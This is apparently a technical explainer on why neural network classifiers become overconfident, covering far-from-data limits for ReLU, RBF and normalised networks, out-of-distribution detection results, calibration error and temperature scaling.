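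Suppose a classifier has two classes, A and B, and the ray has entered its last region by a = 1. If A's logit minus B's is 0.5a − 1, the confidence changes as follows.

| a | Gap (A minus B) | Label | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | B | 62.2% |
| 2 | 0 | tie | 50.0% |
| 10 | 4 | A | 98.2% |
| 20 | 9 | A | 99.99% |

The confidence falls before it rises, and the predicted label changes along the way. The theorem covers only the limit and gives no general estimate of how far from the training data an input must be to approach it. Dividing all the logits by a constant, as temperature scaling does, slows the growth of the gap between them but can't stop it.

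High confidence at a distant point is sometimes reasonable. If x is a clear image of a 7, then scaling it up to ax gives the same 7 with pixel values brighter than white, and "7" is still a sensible label. But the theorem applies to nearly every direction, so the classifier also becomes confident when x is an image of static.

### Scaling a single number

Many classifiers work on tables of measurements, where a mistake may affect only one entry. For example, entering a patient's weight in grams instead of kilograms makes that number 1,000 times larger but leaves the rest of the record unchanged. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) extended the argument to this case. As one input grows, the record again eventually enters a linear region and stays there, and every logit in that region is a linear function of that input. Under conditions on the slopes, the predicted probability of one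 class again approaches 100%.

Ulmer and Cinà also examined ensembles and other methods that combine several networks. Far from the training data, each network's output approaches a fixed set of probabilities, so the average, the variance between networks and similar measures of uncertainty approach fixed values too. They conclude that these methods can't reliably detect out-of-distribution inputs, and *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) restates the conclusion.

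An ensemble's uncertainty stops increasing with distance from the training data, but it doesn't have to level off at a low value. If three of five networks approach certainty in A and the other two in B, the average probability of A approaches 60%, and the disagreement is a useful warning. If all five approach certainty in A, there is no warning. How well the ensemble flags such inputs therefore depends on how often its members agree without having been trained on them, which the convergence argument alone doesn't determine.

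Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Cinà (2024), in *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations*, multiplied single variables in five tabular datasets. They used factors of 10, 100 and 1,000 for three medical datasets, but only 2, 3 and 4 for measurements of beans and wines, where overconfidence appeared at smaller factors. Overconfidence can therefore appear on inputs that are not extremely far from the training data.

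They also proved that if the last layer is linear and the confidence approaches 100% as an input is scaled up, at least one feature entering that layer must grow without limit. If a network keeps these features bounded, its confidence can't approach 100% as Hein and colleagues' theorem describes.

### The opposite result for RBF networks

For RBF networks, whose probabilities even out far from the centres, Hein and colleagues also calculated how far is far enough. The logit of class k is

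f_k(x) = Σ w_kl exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²),

where the x_l are the training examples and the w_kl are weights. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training example. For each pair of classes, add up the absolute differences between their weights, and let W be the largest of these sums. If

r² ≥ (1/γ) ln(W / ln(1 + Kε)),

then every one of the K classes has a probability within ε of 1/K. At distance r, no unit outputs more than exp(−γr²), so no gap between two logits can exceed W exp(−γr²), which shrinks rapidly as r grows.

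For ten classes with ε = 0.01, W = 1,000 and γ = 0.02, the formula gives a distance of 21.5. Any input at least that far from every training digit gets a probability between 9% and 11% for each class. Gaussian static is about 29 from a typical digit, so the guarantee covers it, which is consistent with the RBF network's 0% errors. Raising W to a million increases the distance only to 28.4, because W is inside a logarithm.

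The width of the units matters much more. With γ = 0.002, each unit responds over a wider area, and the required distance is 68. Two valid MNIST images can't be more than 28 apart, so the guarantee would apply to no valid image. Even with γ = 0.02, it doesn't cover static whose pixels are spread evenly between black and white, because that static is only about 16 from a digit. Narrower units would extend the guarantee to that static, but they would also miss more real digits. Goodfellow and colleagues describe this trade-off between precision and recall.

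### Images have a limited range

A pixel can't be darker than black or brighter than white, so the valid images fill a cube, and every ray eventually leaves it. Hein and colleagues therefore note that their theorem doesn't apply directly to images. To measure how far a ray has to go in practice, they tested networks with standard training on static, with each value drawn evenly between 0 and 1. They looked for the smallest scaling factor of at least 1 that raised the confidence to 99.9%, and found one in all 10,000 trials for each network. They then projected the scaled static back into the cube by setting every value above 1 to exactly 1, and counted how many of the resulting images still received more than 95% confidence.

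| Training data | Median factor for 99.9% confidence | Above 95% after projection |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes) | 9.9 | 99.8% |

On MNIST, the classifier soon becomes highly confident along the ray. The original static has a length of about 16. Multiplying it by 1.5 increases the length to 24, which is still shorter than the Gaussian static in Goodfellow and colleagues' test.

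The distances are very different for colour images. The CIFAR-10 static has a length of about 32, and scaling it by 8.1 increases that to about 260. The longest valid image, which is all white, has a length of only 55. The growth in confidence that the theorem guarantees may therefore begin well outside the range of valid images, so the theorem can't by itself explain why a network is confident about a valid image.

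The last column of the table is more worrying because the projected images are valid, but they are quite different from the original static. A factor of 8.1 pushes 88% of the values past white, and a factor of 28.1 pushes 96%, so the projected image is mostly white with scattered coloured specks. It no longer lies on the original ray, so the theorem does not apply to it. The experiment is better seen as a crude search that happens to find fooling images very reliably.

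Confidence can also fall as valid images become less like the training data. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), Kang, Setlur and colleagues studied eight datasets with various shifts, including corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs and artistic renditions of ImageNet's classes. They found that predictions often drift towards a constant as inputs move further out of distribution. This constant is often close to the fixed prediction that, if used for every input, would give the lowest average training loss. For the likelihood loss, that prediction gives each class a probability equal to its frequency in the training set. With ten equally common classes, this is 10% each, the same as the RBF network's output far from its centres.

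The two findings are compatible because the inputs move away from the data in different ways. Before its constant is added, a unit's weighted sum is the length of its input times the length of its weight vector times the cosine of the angle between them. Hein and colleagues keep the angle fixed and increase the input's length. Corrupting a photograph, or replacing it with a drawing, changes the angle but keeps the input's length within the cube's limits. If the new image matches the unit's weights less well, the sum shrinks. When this happens throughout a network, the constants largely determine the output.

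In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) reconcile the findings in a similar way. They suggest that a sufficiently distant input in high dimensions can leave a network outputting little more than its constants. They also point out that a softmax output can't diverge, unlike the output of a network that predicts an unbounded quantity. This limit doesn't prevent overconfidence, because diverging logits drive the softmax toward 100%.

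### Final normalisation layers

Many transformers use GELU units, a smooth version of ReLU units, so the theorem doesn't cover them. The difference probably matters little far from the data. Rocha and colleagues trained a GELU network with one hidden layer to compute x² for inputs between −3 and 3. Outside that range, its output followed nearly straight lines, with a slope of 5.50 on one side and −5.93 on the other. They repeated the test with other widths and random starting weights, and the outputs of 14 of 15 networks grew without limit on both sides. The output of a network of sigmoid units levelled off because each unit's output is bounded.

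A normalisation layer just before the last layer makes a much larger difference. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a feature vector's entries from each entry and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies each entry by a learned scale and adds a learned offset. Multiplying the feature vector by 1,000 leaves the result almost unchanged. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, show that whatever the input, the length of the result is at most

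R = s√d + b,

where d is the number of features, s the size of the largest scale and b the length of the offset vector. RMS normalisation, which divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean, has a similar limit.

Naim and colleagues use this limit to show that a network's numerical predictions are bounded, and the same reasoning works for a classifier. If the last layer is linear, the gap between two logits can't exceed R times the length of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors, plus the difference between their constants. Let G be the largest gap that this allows for any pair of classes. Then the confidence can't exceed

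1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−G)),

which is below 100%. Step 3 of Hein and colleagues' proof fails, since the gaps no longer grow in a straight line for ever.

To see the effect on the two-class ray, suppose the features entering the last layer are 0.5a − 1 and 1, and the gap is the first feature times a weight w. With w = 1 and no normalisation, the confidences are the same as before. RMS normalisation divides both features by √(((0.5a − 1)² + 1)/2).

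| a | No normalisation, w = 1 | Normalised, w = 1 | Normalised, w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.2% | 65.3% | 95.9% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 98.2% | 79.8% | 99.9% |
| 20 | 99.99% | 80.3% | 99.9% |
| limit | 100% | 80.4% | 99.9% |

With a final normalisation layer, confidence no longer has to approach 100% far from the training data, but it can still level off at a high value. The level depends on the weights of the last layer, which training pushes towards high confidence on the training data. If a network gives a clear photograph 99.9%, its upper limit must be at least 99.9%, and the argument doesn't rule out static reaching that limit. The limit can also be so high that it hardly matters. With 768 features, scales of 1 and no offsets, R is 27.7. If the weight vectors of any two classes are a distance of 1 apart and the constants are equal, the formula allows a thousand-class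 network to come within one part in a billion of 100%.

Whether a normalisation layer bounds the features depends on its position. Naim and colleagues point out that normalisation inside a transformer's blocks doesn't bound them by itself, because residual connections add each block's input to its output. A very large input can therefore bypass the internal normalisation layers. Batch normalisation, common in image classifiers, doesn't bound the features either. After training, it usually divides by fixed numbers computed from the training data, so it is a linear step.

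Naim and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the values of a polynomial from examples. When the correct values moved well outside the training range, the predictions levelled off at fixed limits. Versions trained without the final normalisation had no such limits, but their errors still grew sharply. The experiment shows that trained networks can reach such a limit, but it doesn't show how confident a classifier would be at one, because these transformers predicted numbers rather than classes.

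Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) prove in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that a single layer normalisation anywhere in a fully connected network is enough to keep the average output, taken over random starting weights, below a limit that depends on the training data. Without layer normalisation, the average output grows without limit for some training sets. The proof applies to infinitely wide networks trained to convergence on a squared-error loss. The result is consistent with Naim and colleagues' warning about internal normalisation, because these networks have no residual connections to carry a large input around the layer.

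The outputs of a finite network with fixed weights are bounded, because every layer after the normalisation receives a vector of bounded length. But Ziomek and colleagues show that this bound can be arbitrarily large across all the sets of weights that fit the training data equally well. Their guarantee therefore depends on which of these sets training finds.

Ziomek and colleagues also tested the idea on protein measurements, training on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms and testing on larger ones. Networks with layer normalisation explained 50% of the variance among the larger proteins, compared with 31% for a network without it, which made more extreme predictions. On new proteins in the original size range, the difference was at most two percentage points. They caution that a bounded prediction can still be wrong, since some quantities keep growing outside the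 range of the training data.

There is less evidence about classifiers. Azizmalayeri and colleagues report that transformers trained on tabular data are only marginally overconfident. Bounded features may partly explain this, but transformers also differ from plain ReLU classifiers in other ways, such as their use of attention. A fairer test would scale the same inputs for two classifiers that differ only in whether they have a final normalisation layer.

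## How confidence behaves on typical out-of-distribution inputs

The unfamiliar inputs an image classifier receives are usually photographs of things outside its classes, and few are scaled far beyond the training data. Its confidence is usually lower on such photographs than on familiar images. Hendrycks and Gimpel found this pattern in classifiers of images, text and speech. The table gives some of their results.

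| Trained on | Tested on | Mean confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SUN (photographs of scenes) | 72% | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian static | 77% | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-100 | SUN | 56% | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian static | 77% | 0.88 |
| MNIST | other handwritten characters | 86% | 0.96 |
| MNIST | printed characters | 92% | 0.85 |
| film reviews | product reviews | 62% | 0.95 |
| newspaper text | weblogs | 93% | 0.61 |

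As with the MNIST static, familiar inputs usually scored higher still, so Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed using confidence as a detector that flags any input scoring below a threshold. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and says their baseline was still hard to beat five years later. The survey also notes that the detector works without a model of p(x), which Nguyen and colleagues had expected a classifier to need.

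The weblogs are the clear failure in the table, but Hendrycks and Gimpel note that they are unusually close to the training text. The classifier in that test labels each word by part of speech. Most words in a weblog have a correct label that the classifier could have learned from newspaper text, so much of its 93% confidence may be justified.

### Standard networks on photographs and noise

Hein and colleagues measured the average confidence of four networks with standard training. Half of their noise images were training images with the pixels shuffled, and the other half were random values. They blurred both kinds and stretched the contrast so that the values ran from black to white. For the last column, they then searched for pixel changes of up to 30% of that range that would raise the confidence.

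| Trained on | Own test images | Other images | Noise | Noise after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | letters 82.1%, clothing 65.4%, grey photographs 49.2% | 46.3% | 100.0% |
| SVHN | 98.0% | CIFAR-10 73.2%, CIFAR-100 73.0% | 72.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | SVHN 80.0%, CIFAR-100 76.4% | 82.5% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | SVHN 57.0%, CIFAR-10 56.0% | 61.4% | 100.0% |

Before the search, every network was less confident on unfamiliar images than on its own test images, but the difference was often too small to be very useful. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs also accepted 78% of the house numbers and 82% of the noise.

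The MNIST network's confidence fell steadily as the images became less like digits. But the CIFAR-10 network was more confident about noise than about CIFAR-100 photographs, which look far more like its training images.

The 46.3% for MNIST seems to conflict with the 91% that Hendrycks and Gimpel measured on static, and with Goodfellow and colleagues' test, in which a maxout network failed on nearly every image. But the tests used different inputs and networks. Gaussian static can contain values darker than black or brighter than white, while Hein and colleagues' noise can't. Their noise is also blurred, which makes neighbouring pixels similar, and the shuffled images have the same mix of dark and light pixels as real digits before blurring. Hein and colleagues used a convolutional network trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is known to reduce overconfidence, whereas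 Hendrycks and Gimpel used a small fully connected network.

Hendrycks and Gimpel's results suggest that the type of static explains only part of the gap. When they drew each pixel uniformly from a fixed range, the same network's mean confidence was 83%, only 8 points lower than on Gaussian static. The rest of the gap must come from the other differences, which neither group varied one at a time. Hein and colleagues' MNIST network also doesn't have low confidence on all noise. Its confidence soon rose to nearly 100% when they scaled up unblurred static.

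### Drift towards a constant prediction

Kang and colleagues found that as inputs become less familiar, predictions drift towards the best constant prediction, which for a classifier is the frequency of each class. This drift may lower confidence on unfamiliar inputs. In their simplest demonstrations, the average prediction moved towards equal probabilities as they rotated images of a 6 further or added more noise to photographs of cars.

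To test this more widely, they measured how unfamiliar each set of inputs was by training a simple classifier to tell the new inputs from the training inputs. The score was the average probability that this classifier gave to the correct answer for the new inputs. A score of 0.5 means that it couldn't tell them apart, and 1 means that it separated them perfectly. Across eight datasets, which included photographs, sketches and product reviews, the networks' predictions were closer to the best constant when this score was higher. The networks tested included convolutional networks and transformers.

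The drift can also make outputs larger. Some of the networks predicted a number and a variance expressing their uncertainty. The best constant prediction for such a network has a large variance, and the predicted variance did grow as the inputs became less familiar.

Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the features inside the network. A trained layer responds strongly only to the limited set of directions that its training features occupy. The features of unfamiliar inputs lie partly outside these directions, so the weighted sums shrink from layer to layer until the constants dominate. When they set the features at a late layer to zero, leaving only the constants, the output was close to the best constant prediction. They saw similar trends in networks with batch normalisation, with layer normalisation and with neither.

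For example, suppose the biases in a ten-class network's last layer are equal, and on a familiar image the top logit exceeds each of the others by 5, which gives a confidence of 94%. If the feature vector keeps its direction but shrinks to half its length, the gap falls to 2.5 and the confidence to 58%. At a quarter of the length the confidence is 28%, and at zero it is 10%.

They also proved a version of this for simplified networks with two classes, ReLU units and no constants (biases) except in the last layer. In sufficiently deep and wide networks, training produces weights that suppress almost everything outside a single direction in each layer. Features that have almost no component along this direction in any one layer produce a small output. The final constant depends on the training examples closest to the decision boundary, so it reflects the class frequencies only if those examples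 have roughly the same mix of labels as the whole training set.

Kang and colleagues report two exceptions. Altering digits with the fast gradient sign method moved the predictions further from the constant and made the features larger than those of the original digits. The second exception was a network that estimated people's ages from photographs. Blurring the faces had the expected effect, but scattering random specks over them made the features larger and the estimated ages higher. Kang and colleagues suggest the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

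Most of the shifted inputs in these experiments, such as rotated digits and sketches of dogs, still had a correct label. The experiments are therefore better evidence about degraded or unusual examples of known classes than about inputs that belong to no class. Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had 82.5% confidence on noise, so it had drifted very little towards 10%. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet predict when the drift will occur or how far it will go.

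Even when predictions drift toward the best constant prediction, that constant has low confidence only if no class is much more common than the rest. If 95% of a medical classifier's training scans were healthy, its best constant prediction would be "healthy" with 95% confidence, and it could give that answer for an unreadable scan. Rocha and colleagues argue that convergence to a constant can be more dangerous than wild extrapolation because a plausible output raises less suspicion.

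A different training target can make the constant prediction more useful. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each possible action. A correct label earned 1 point, a wrong label lost 4, and abstaining earned 0. With ten equally common classes, always giving the same label earns −3.5 points on average, so the best constant prediction favours abstaining. These networks abstained more often as the inputs became less familiar. Ordinary classifiers almost never abstained, because abstaining had never been the right answer in training.

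*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) derives a similar convergence for models that classify the rows of a table by comparing them with labelled rows. It assumes that a new row can be so unfamiliar that the model weights all the labelled rows nearly equally. Every such row then gets the same prediction.

### Why softmax confidence often works

Softmax confidence can often help separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, even though a softmax has no obvious way to register unfamiliarity. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) note that softmax-based detectors typically reach AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.99, and that methods designed to capture uncertainty usually add only 0.01 to 0.05. They attribute the softmax's performance to two tendencies of trained networks, one in how the last layer arranges the classes and the other in the features that reach that layer.

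The last layer has a weight vector for each class. Pearce and colleagues show that, under some simplifying assumptions, the loss is lowest when the vectors have equal lengths and point as far apart as possible. With three classes, they are 120 degrees apart. Trained networks come fairly close to this arrangement, although the vectors for related classes, such as dog breeds, point in more similar directions. Spacing the vectors evenly leaves more room between the classes, where confidence is low.

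One experiment tested whether the spacing of the class vectors matters by training small networks on three of the MNIST digits and then showing them pictures of clothing. The class vectors were fixed in various arrangements in some networks and learned during training in others. All the networks classified about 99.5% of the digits correctly, but confidence separated clothing from digits well only in those with evenly spaced or learned vectors.

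The other tendency is that a deep network filters its input for features that distinguish the training classes. Unfamiliar images usually contain fewer of these features, or contain them in unusual combinations. Pearce and colleagues summarise the effect on confidence in an approximate formula,

confidence = 1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−‖z‖(c + 1/(K − 1)))),

where K is the number of classes, ‖z‖ is the length of the feature vector and c is the cosine of the angle between the features and the nearest class vector. The formula assumes evenly spaced class vectors and features equally far in angle from all the other classes. With ten classes, a length of 10 and a cosine of 1 give a confidence of 99.99%. Halving the length reduces this only to 96.6%, and lowering the cosine to 0.4 instead reduces it to 94.9%. Doing both reduces it to 58.9%.

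*Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) also finds that unfamiliar images have shorter feature vectors, even in networks trained with the ordinary likelihood loss.

Pearce and colleagues argue that the familiar diagrams of two-input classifiers, in which confidence increases with distance from the data, are misleading. A network with two inputs has almost no features to extract, and the most obvious way to make an outlier is to increase the values of a training example. Neither is true of images, which have many pixels, each with a limited range of values.

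They also investigated why confidence sometimes fails to separate familiar from unfamiliar images. One possible cause is extrapolation, where an unfamiliar image has features unlike those of any training image but still gets high confidence. Another is overlap, where the network maps an unfamiliar image to the same features as a familiar one, so no score computed from those features can tell them apart. To estimate how much each contributes, they fitted a Gaussian mixture to the training features and used its density as an alternative score. They attributed its improvement over the softmax to extrapolation and real ambiguity between training classes, and its remaining shortfall from a perfect AUROC to overlap.

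| Trained on | AUROC lost to extrapolation and ambiguity | AUROC lost to overlap |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.032 | 0.005 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.097 | 0.015 |
| SVHN | 0.023 | 0.068 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.036 | 0.107 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.020 | 0.175 |
| average | 0.042 | 0.074 |

Pearce and colleagues conclude from the averages that overlap matters more. The individual rows support this for the colour photographs, but extrapolation and ambiguity matter more for the two sets of simple grey images. The estimate also depends on how well the bell curves fit, because any error in the density counts as overlap. The unfamiliar images all came from unrelated datasets, so the results don't cover fooling images or adversarial examples.

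### Average, worst case and limit

A ReLU network can have low average confidence on unfamiliar images and still, as the theorem states, become certain far from the training data. The average covers a chosen set of inputs, while the theorem describes the limit as an input is scaled up indefinitely. The worst case is a third measure, the confidence on the most confident input that a search can find. Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 82.5% on noise and 100.0% after such a search. Scaling up static also made the network almost certain.

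Average confidence is a poor guide to the worst case because inputs that get very high confidence can be too rare to affect the average. If a network gave 100% confidence to one noise image in a million and 10% to the rest, its average would still be about 10%, but a search that followed the gradient might find that one image quickly. In Hein and colleagues' test, the search took at most 200 steps, and the resulting images still looked like noise. The AUROC between CIFAR-10 photographs and noise fell from 0.83 before the search to 0.035 after it, which means the network was almost always more confident about the resulting noise images than about the photographs.

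Pearce and colleagues trained a network on digits reduced to 9 by 9 black or white pixels, then showed it about 134 million random patterns. The patterns it classified most confidently had noisy features that resembled digits, which supports the idea that networks filter for familiar features. But there are 2⁸¹ possible patterns, so the sample contained only one in 18 quadrillion of them and may have missed the ones the network would classify most confidently.

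Unfamiliar inputs tend to match a network's weights poorly, which keeps average confidence low, but a search can change an input until it matches them well. This would explain the larger features that Kang and colleagues found in digits altered by the gradient sign method. Their proof covers only inputs up to a fixed length, so it doesn't apply as input length goes to infinity.

For a camera that sometimes photographs unexpected objects, the relevant measure is the classifier's average confidence on those objects. Worst-case confidence matters if someone is trying to fool the classifier. The limit of confidence as inputs grow is most relevant to measurements with no natural maximum, such as a weight entered in the wrong units.

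### Large pretrained models

Pretraining on a large and varied set of images can reduce the overlap between familiar and unfamiliar features. Pearce and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained network on one of five tasks, which included classifying satellite images, pets and flowers, and used images from the other four as unfamiliar inputs. Softmax confidence alone distinguished familiar from unfamiliar inputs with an average AUROC of 0.99. But these tasks have little in common, so their images are easier to tell apart than those of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

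Newer models can also separate more similar datasets. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) used DINOv3, a large vision model trained without labels. A detector fitted to DINOv3's features, without fine-tuning the model, separated CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 0.943. In *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), features from the earlier DINOv2 outperformed those of five other pretrained models. Both results depend on detectors that examine the features directly, so they don't show that a classifier built on the same features would have low softmax confidence on out-of-distribution inputs.

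*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) measures softmax confidence and finds that current vision models tend to be underconfident on familiar images. Corrupting the images moves these models only slightly towards overconfidence, while older models move further. The corrupted images still belong to classes the models were trained on.

Large models still do badly on objects that closely resemble a known class. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) collects 655 images from ImageNet's validation set that show none of its 1,000 classes. One, labelled an electric ray in ImageNet, shows a small fish called a Denison barb. Two annotators examined each candidate separately, a third joined them to settle disagreements, and they kept an image only if they agreed on what it showed.

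Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight classifiers, each with 21 detection scores that included softmax confidence. They set each threshold to accept 95% of the valid ImageNet images. With its best score, the oldest network, ResNet50, still accepted 80.2% of the 655 images, and a classifier built on the largest DINOv3 model accepted 64.4%. No combination of model and score accepted fewer than 51%, even with models that compare images with captions, like CLIP.

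These images are harder than a random selection of unfamiliar objects, because human checkers had already mistaken each one for an example of some class. More than half show a close relative of that class, such as a different breed or species. ImageNet's training photographs probably include similar mistakes, so some of the classifiers' confidence may come from training on mislabeled images like these.

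## Calibration and overfitting of the likelihood loss

Classifiers can also be too confident about familiar inputs, such as new photographs from the same source as the training set. Unlike static, these inputs have correct labels, so one can compare a classifier's confidence with how often it is right. Guo and colleagues made this comparison for networks of 2017 and found that most were overconfident. They attributed much of this to an unusual kind of overfitting that affected the predicted probabilities but not the predicted labels.

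A classifier is calibrated if, for every p,

P(the label is correct | the confidence is p) = p.

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration is defined for a particular distribution of inputs, normally the one behind the training data, and a classifier that is calibrated on one distribution may not be calibrated on another. A calibrated classifier can also be inaccurate. If ten digits are equally common, a classifier that always answers "3" with 10% confidence is perfectly calibrated but can't tell the digits apart.

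### Measuring calibration error

The expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts predictions into groups, called bins, by their confidence. In each bin it takes the absolute difference between the mean confidence and the accuracy, then averages these gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total. The table works this out for 100 invented predictions.

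| Confidence range | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 62% | 7% | 1.4% |
| 70–90% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 80% | 10% | 3.0% |
| 90–100% | 50 | 45 | 90% | 98% | 8% | 4.0% |

The ECE is the sum of the last column, 8.4%. This classifier is overconfident in every bin, so the ECE equals its overall mean confidence of 85.4% minus its overall accuracy of 77%.

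The ECE depends on how the predictions are binned. Suppose the middle bin consists of 15 predictions at 72%, of which 13 are right, and 15 at 88%, of which 8 are right. The classifier is underconfident about the first 15 and badly overconfident about the others, but the errors partly cancel within the bin. Splitting the bin in two raises the ECE from 8.4% to 12.8%. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work showing that this cancellation tends to make the binned ECE too low. It also reports the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcomes.

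Very small bins cause the opposite error, making a calibrated classifier look miscalibrated. A perfectly calibrated classifier that makes 25 predictions at 80% confidence will often get 18 or 22 right instead of 20, and chance alone produces an average gap of about 6 percentage points between its accuracy and its confidence.

In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) point out two other weaknesses of the ECE. A trained network gives most inputs very high confidence, so the top bin dominates the ECE when bins have equal width. They therefore also use bins with equal numbers of predictions. The ECE also uses only the largest probability for each input, so they compute a version that includes the probabilities of all the classes.

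### The networks of 2017

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana reported in 2005 that neural networks were typically well calibrated on two-class problems. Guo and colleagues found that this was no longer true of the larger networks adopted since. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet with 110 layers was more accurate than the five-layer LeNet, but its ECE was 16.53%, compared with LeNet's 4.85%. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) note in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* that another of Guo and colleagues' networks, a wide ResNet, had a mean confidence of 87% on CIFAR-100 but an accuracy of 72%. Its ECE was 15.0%, equal to the gap between confidence and accuracy.

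Guo and colleagues then varied four features of the networks:

- **Depth.** Adding layers to a ResNet raised its ECE substantially.
- **Width.** Adding filters to each layer of a 14-layer ResNet had the same effect.
- **Batch normalisation.** A six-layer network was slightly more accurate with it, but worse calibrated.
- **Weight decay.** Calibration kept improving as they increased this penalty on large weights, well past the point at which accuracy was highest.

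They say they can't claim causality, but the changes that worsened calibration either gave a network more capacity to fit its training set or removed a restraint on fitting it.

The clearest evidence of overfitting came from a 110-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 with stochastic depth, which skips layers at random during training. When the experimenters reduced the learning rate at epoch 250, the test error and the test likelihood loss dropped immediately. The test loss then rose for the rest of training, so by the usual criterion the network was overfitting, even though its test error fell from 29% to 27%.

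### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues repaired most of the miscalibration by dividing every logit by the same number, T, before applying the softmax. They call T the temperature and choose the value that gives the lowest likelihood loss on held-out images. This doesn't change the network's weights or the labels it predicts.

| Data | Network | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 110 layers | 16.53% | 1.26% |
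| CIFAR-100 | LeNet, 5 layers | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, 110 layers | 4.6% | 0.83% |
| ImageNet | ResNet, 152 layers | 5.48% | 1.86% |
| 20 News (news articles) | averaging network, 3 layers | 8.02% | 4.11% |
| Reuters (news articles) | averaging network, 3 layers | 0.85% | 0.91% |

More flexible corrections did no better. One multiplies the logits by a full matrix, which for CIFAR-100 means fitting 10,100 parameters to 5,000 held-out images. It overfitted those images and raised the ResNet's ECE to 25.49%. Another allows a separate factor for each class, but the fitted factors were nearly equal. The logits of these networks therefore seem to have been too large by roughly the same factor for every class, and any explanation of their overconfidence should account for that.

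### How confidence outgrows accuracy

Suppose that a network has learned to classify every training example correctly.

1. On each training example, the correct class has the highest logit. Multiplying all the logits by 1.1 widens the gap between it and the others, which raises its probability and lowers the loss.
2. This is true whatever the current size of the logits, so no finite size gives the lowest training loss.
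3. The multiplication leaves every label unchanged, on training and test examples alike.
4. On the test examples that the network gets wrong, the multiplication widens the lead of a wrong class and the loss rises. Training can't correct this, because the training set contains no such examples.

A two-class network with the same gap c between its logits on every input shows the size of the effect. Its confidence is always 1/(1 + e^(−c)). It is right on all of its training examples and on 90% of test examples, so its losses are

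training loss = ln(1 + e^(−c)),

test loss = 0.9 ln(1 + e^(−c)) + 0.1 ln(1 + e^c).

| Gap c | Training loss | Test loss | Confidence | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.413 | 73.1% | 90% |
| 2.20 | 0.105 | 0.325 | 90.0% | 90% |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.418 | 98.2% | 90% |
| 6 | 0.0025 | 0.602 | 99.75% | 90% |

The test loss is lowest at c = ln 9, or about 2.20, where the confidence equals the accuracy. As c increases further, the training loss keeps falling but the test loss rises. Between c = 2.20 and c = 6, the loss on each correct test prediction falls from 0.105 to 0.0025, while the loss on each wrong one rises from 2.30 to 6.00. The increase on the 10% that are wrong outweighs the decrease on the 90% that are correct.

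Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2.73 brings the gap from 6 back to 2.20 and calibrates the network exactly. Real networks have different gaps on different inputs, so a single temperature usually leaves some calibration error.

This can happen even if the network gets some training examples wrong. If it were right on 99% of them, the training loss would be lowest at a gap of ln 99, or 4.6, which gives a confidence of 99%. The network would be calibrated on its training set but overconfident by 9 percentage points on new inputs. *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2026) found this pattern in networks that estimate the shape of a scene from images and give a confidence for each pixel. When the experimenters trained the part of the network that produces the confidence until its training loss was as low as possible, it was calibrated on the training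 frames and overconfident on others.

### Weights that grow without limit

The example shows that larger logits would lower the training loss, but not that training actually produces them. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) prove that it does for linear classifiers when the data are separable, meaning that some linear classifier gets every training example right. Under gradient descent with small enough steps, the weights after t steps are

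w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is a fixed vector and the remainder ρ(t) grows much more slowly than ln t. The length of the weight vector therefore increases for ever.

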